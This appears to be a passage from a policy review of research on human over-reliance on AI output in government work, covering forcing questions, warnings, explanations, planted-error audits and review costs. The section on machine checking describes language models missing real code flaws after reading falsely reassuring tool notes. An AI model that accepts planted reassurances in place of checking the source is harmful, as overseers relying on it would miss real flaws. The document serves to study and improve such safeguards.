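| Planted errors | Show how many errors a reviewer finds |
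| Training | Corrects the reader's idea of the error rate and may speed up checking |

Much of the research tests these measures on questions with a right answer. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that fewer studies cover writing, where people want a usable draft and few interruptions. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that generated text is also harder to score, because it can be partly correct or a matter of opinion.

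### Making people stop and think

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to office work. The researchers gave 214 people five writing jobs, such as tidying up council minutes or summarising a news article. GPT-4o had produced a plan and a draft for each job, and the researchers had added one error to each of three plans: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps.

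Before giving their final assessment, some participants had to say what the AI had assumed at one step of its plan. Others had to say what would happen if the most important step failed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

Over-reliance was lowest in the group given the question about assumptions and highest in the group given the question about failure. The difference between them was statistically significant but small (0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1), and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The abstract's claim that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" is stronger than these results support.

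A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to show that answering the assumptions question cut people's odds of an accurate assessment to less than half the control group's (odds ratio 0.45). But this analysis ranks all four groups in the reverse order of the raw scores. It also shows people doing better on the plans with errors, while the raw scores show them doing worse. Right answers were probably coded as wrong in one of the analyses.

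The raw scores are more plausible, because a participant could assess an error-free plan correctly without noticing anything. If the second analysis is the reversed one, the assumptions question more than halved the odds of a wrong assessment, which would be good evidence that the question helps. Ghosh and colleagues would need to recheck their coding before an agency relied on either reading. Participants found the question about failure more helpful, although it had the worst results, so an agency should not choose prompts by asking staff which they like.

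An older idea is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before accepting a decision aid's advice, with 199 participants. Together, these methods reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, which is a problem for agencies that most want to reach the staff least inclined to check.

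The effect does not always carry over to professional judgements. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 participants in which three such measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The measures were least effective for participants who dislike effortful thinking.

### Warnings and stated uncertainty

A warning is an easy safeguard to add. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students received feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in support of the other. Half the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

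Students changed their diagnosis almost as often without the warning (15.3% of the time) as with it (15.9%), but the margin of error is wide enough that the warning could have halved or doubled the odds of a change. The researchers made the cases ambiguous on purpose, so changing a diagnosis was not necessarily a mistake. The trial therefore measured how much the advice influenced students, and cannot show whether a warning helps people reject wrong advice.

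Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested safeguards with both right and wrong advice in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw the advice with a disclaimer, another saw it with highlighting on words where the model's confidence was low, and a third saw the reasoning without the answer. A control group saw plain advice.

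All three measures tended to make people rely less on the advice, including when it was right. Only the disclaimer made people better at choosing when to rely on the advice, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect. It marks words to which the model gave a low probability, which may not be the false ones. Leaving out the answer made people rely more on themselves, but they took significantly longer.

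The two experiments may have found different effects of warnings because their participants differed in how much they trusted the advice to begin with. The medical students gave ChatGPT's advice about half the weight that people usually give to advice in such studies, so there was little trust for a warning to reduce. Everyone in both experiments answered before seeing any advice, so neither experiment tests whether answering first helps.

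A warning may lower people's trust in AI without changing their behaviour. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a research review, describes an intervention that taught people to be wary of AI as a source of information. Their general trust in AI fell, but specific false statements from it influenced their reasoning as much as before. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) concludes that organisations still need audit trails, review processes and a way to escalate important cases.

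Stated uncertainty helps only if the model is less certain when it is wrong. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time. It multiplies that rate by how often a model words a wrong answer confidently:

risk = share of confident answers people rely on × share of answers that are confident and wrong

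The risk was almost 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. An agency can reduce this risk without changing its staff, by choosing a model whose answers sound unsure when they are likely to be wrong.

### When explanations help

An explanation can make checking easier by pointing to the sentence in the file that matters, but it can also persuade readers that no check is necessary. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how easy the explanation is to verify. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. An official can easily check an explanation such as "the claimant's income exceeds the limit on page 4", but would have to assess the whole claim to judge whether it "shows several indicators of risk".

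*Show me the evidence* (2026) tested explanations shown alongside evidence. An AI system judged eight factual claims and got half of them wrong, and 208 people decided whether to use its verdict or do more research. Everyone saw how certain the system was and could open two evidence documents on the same screen. Two groups also received an explanation in ordinary prose, either of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty.

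| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. The explanations made people less likely to read all the evidence, but no better or worse at spotting wrong verdicts. Reading less did no measurable harm in this experiment, perhaps because the explanations summarised the evidence and some readers noticed when the two disagreed. If an explanation had left out the document that contradicted it, readers who skipped the evidence would have had no way to know.

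Participants were much better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones than the Los Angeles caseworkers were at judging their chatbot's answers. Access to evidence probably helped, but every group had it, so the experiment cannot show how much. Participants also had up to five minutes for each claim, which a busy office may not allow.

Where the evidence appears seems to matter. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened every document, whereas in earlier studies that *Show me the evidence* cites, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. A summary tool should therefore show the original passage beside each statement. The Home Office's asylum summaries had no references.

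People also responded to cues that did not help them judge whether the AI was right. They used the AI's verdict 62.6% of the time when its stated certainty was high and 46.5% when it was low, although the researchers had chosen the claims so that certainty was unrelated to accuracy. Some trusted evidence more because it contained statistics, without knowing where the numbers came from.

### A second check by a machine

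Agencies short of reviewers may ask one AI system to check another. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how language models treat another program's findings. They had the models look for security flaws in computer code and gave them notes from an analysis tool. In some of the notes, the researchers had falsely reported that a safety check was present or missing.

Falsely reassuring notes about code reduced the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that raised false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. Telling a model to be suspicious of the notes seemed to help at first, but the improvement disappeared on new examples. A separate step that compared each note with the code worked better. It raised one model's accuracy on falsely reassuring notes by 12 percentage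 points. A second model gained about half as much, which was not statistically significant.

These results are about models reading code, so they are not direct evidence about officials. They do suggest that a second model is a poor safeguard if it reads only the first model's conclusion. It should receive the original file and check each statement separately, including any statement that there is no problem. Staff at US Central Command reportedly expected their software to flag old intelligence, and when software gives no warning, people can easily assume that it has completed the check.

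### Training and planted errors

Neither the trial of 44 AI-trained doctors in Pakistan nor the West Point study included a comparison group of similar people without training, so neither measures how much training helps. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, nevertheless treats the Pakistan trial as proof that training cannot overcome automation bias. It also describes the gap between the trial's two groups as the effect of exposure to AI, but both groups had AI advice.

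The content of training probably matters more than its length. Practice on real summaries, with immediate feedback, could teach people where a particular tool goes wrong, whereas a lecture about hallucination changes what they believe about AI in general. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, feedback combined with payment led people to reject more wrong answers.

Planting errors in summaries would give reviewers practice at catching mistakes and test how well they do it. An agency could take accurate summaries, delete an important fact from some, change a date in others, and mix them into the normal queue. It would correct the altered summaries before anyone acted on them. The method works for research, since Ghosh and colleagues and the Pakistani trial both used it, but neither study tested whether regular use makes reviewers more careful.

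The agency would need to plant a fair number of errors. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. If they find 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 69%. Waiting for natural errors would be slower. At an error rate of 2%, staff would have to review 1,000 summaries to come across 20 errors, and nobody would know about the ones they missed.

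Planted errors also let evaluators interpret override rates. If 2% of summaries are wrong, a reviewer who rejects exactly those has the same override rate as one who rejects 2% at random, but only the first would reliably catch the planted errors.

### What agencies check in practice

Audits have looked at documents more than at reviewers. The Treasury's inspector general, for example, found gaps in the Internal Revenue Service's records. These records are necessary, but an agency could complete them all and still have reviewers who miss most errors.

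The Government Accountability Office has examined how the Defense Department, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration buy AI. The office found that agencies learned lessons separately and failed to share them, according to *The government's AI efficiency numbers look good. That should worry you*, a FedScoop opinion article by Jonathan Aberman, a company chief executive. Aberman argues that most agency training teaches staff to operate the tools. He also argues that most agencies cannot objectively tell whether people's own contribution improves or declines when they work with AI, but this is his own view, and a report on purchasing would not settle it.

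Some agencies, including the Labor Department, have stopped using AI systems because safeguards were missing, not because of a measured rate of harmful errors. The Home Office's asylum pilot measured how often its tool produced faulty summaries, but not how many of them an ordinary decision-maker would have caught.

Better records allowed the hotline study to compare the score on the screen with the correct score and with what staff then did. An agency that keeps the AI's output, the official's decision and any later correction could make the same comparison for its own staff.

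### What a stricter check costs

In an invented example, an agency uses a language model to write 1,000 summaries, 20 of which contain a serious error. Checking a summary takes five minutes and catches 60% of these errors, so checking all 1,000 takes about 83 hours and finds 12 errors. If the agency can rank the summaries by risk, and the top 200 contain 15 of the errors, checking only those takes about 17 hours and finds 9.

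| Check | Hours | Errors found | Errors missed | Hours per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 summaries | 83 | 12 | 8 | 6.9 |
| Top 200, good ranking (15 errors) | 17 | 9 | 11 | 1.9 |
| Top 200, ranking no better than chance (4 errors) | 17 | 2.4 | 17.6 | 6.9 |
| Top 200, misleading ranking (1 error) | 17 | 0.6 | 19.4 | 28 |
| Top 200 checked twice, good ranking | 33 | 12.6 | 7.4 | 2.6 |

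With a good ranking, checking the other 800 summaries would take 67 hours and find only three more errors. Having a second reviewer check the top 200 is a better use of time, because it finds more errors in total than a single check of every summary and takes less than half the hours. This assumes that the second reviewer finds 60% of the errors the first one missed. The gain will be smaller if the remaining errors are hard to see or if the second reviewer knows that a colleague has already approved the summary.

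A bad ranking is dangerous because reviewers who find two errors in 200 summaries may conclude that the tool has improved, while about 18 errors go undetected. This could easily happen if the agency ranked summaries by the model's own confidence, since mistakes the model was confident about would go to the bottom of the list.

To detect this, the agency could also check 100 of the other 800 summaries at random, which takes about eight hours. Reviewers would learn little from one batch, because they would expect to find less than one error if the ranking is good and about one if it is useless. After six batches, they would expect about two errors with a good ranking and about seven with a useless one.

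The ranking should also account for how much harm an error could cause. A summary with a 1% chance of wrongly ending a disability payment may need checking more than one with a 10% chance of giving the wrong office address.

### Rejecting good advice

Safeguards that make people more suspicious of AI can also lead them to reject correct answers. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes earlier research in which forcing people to think reduced their reliance on both wrong and right predictions. Bo and colleagues found a similar effect with advice from language models.

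Safeguards that also make officials reject right answers do the most harm when the AI is usually right. Suppose a tool is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and a new warning makes officials 20 percentage points less likely to accept wrong answers and 5 points less likely to accept right ones. They reject 10 more wrong answers and about 48 more right ones. If every rejected answer leads to the opposite decision, the warning reduces overall harm only when acting on a wrong answer is nearly five times as harmful as rejecting a right one. The difference could be that large for a missile strike, but probably not for a routine grant.

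The calculation changes if officials open the file when they doubt a summary. At 10 minutes each, checking the 58 extra rejections would take just under 10 hours. If the file settles each case correctly, the office avoids 10 errors, with about an hour of checking for each. Participants in *Show me the evidence* had this option and chose more research for about a quarter of the correct verdicts. An agency that adds warnings also has to give its staff time to read the file, or some will turn down valid claims because a correct summary looked suspicious.
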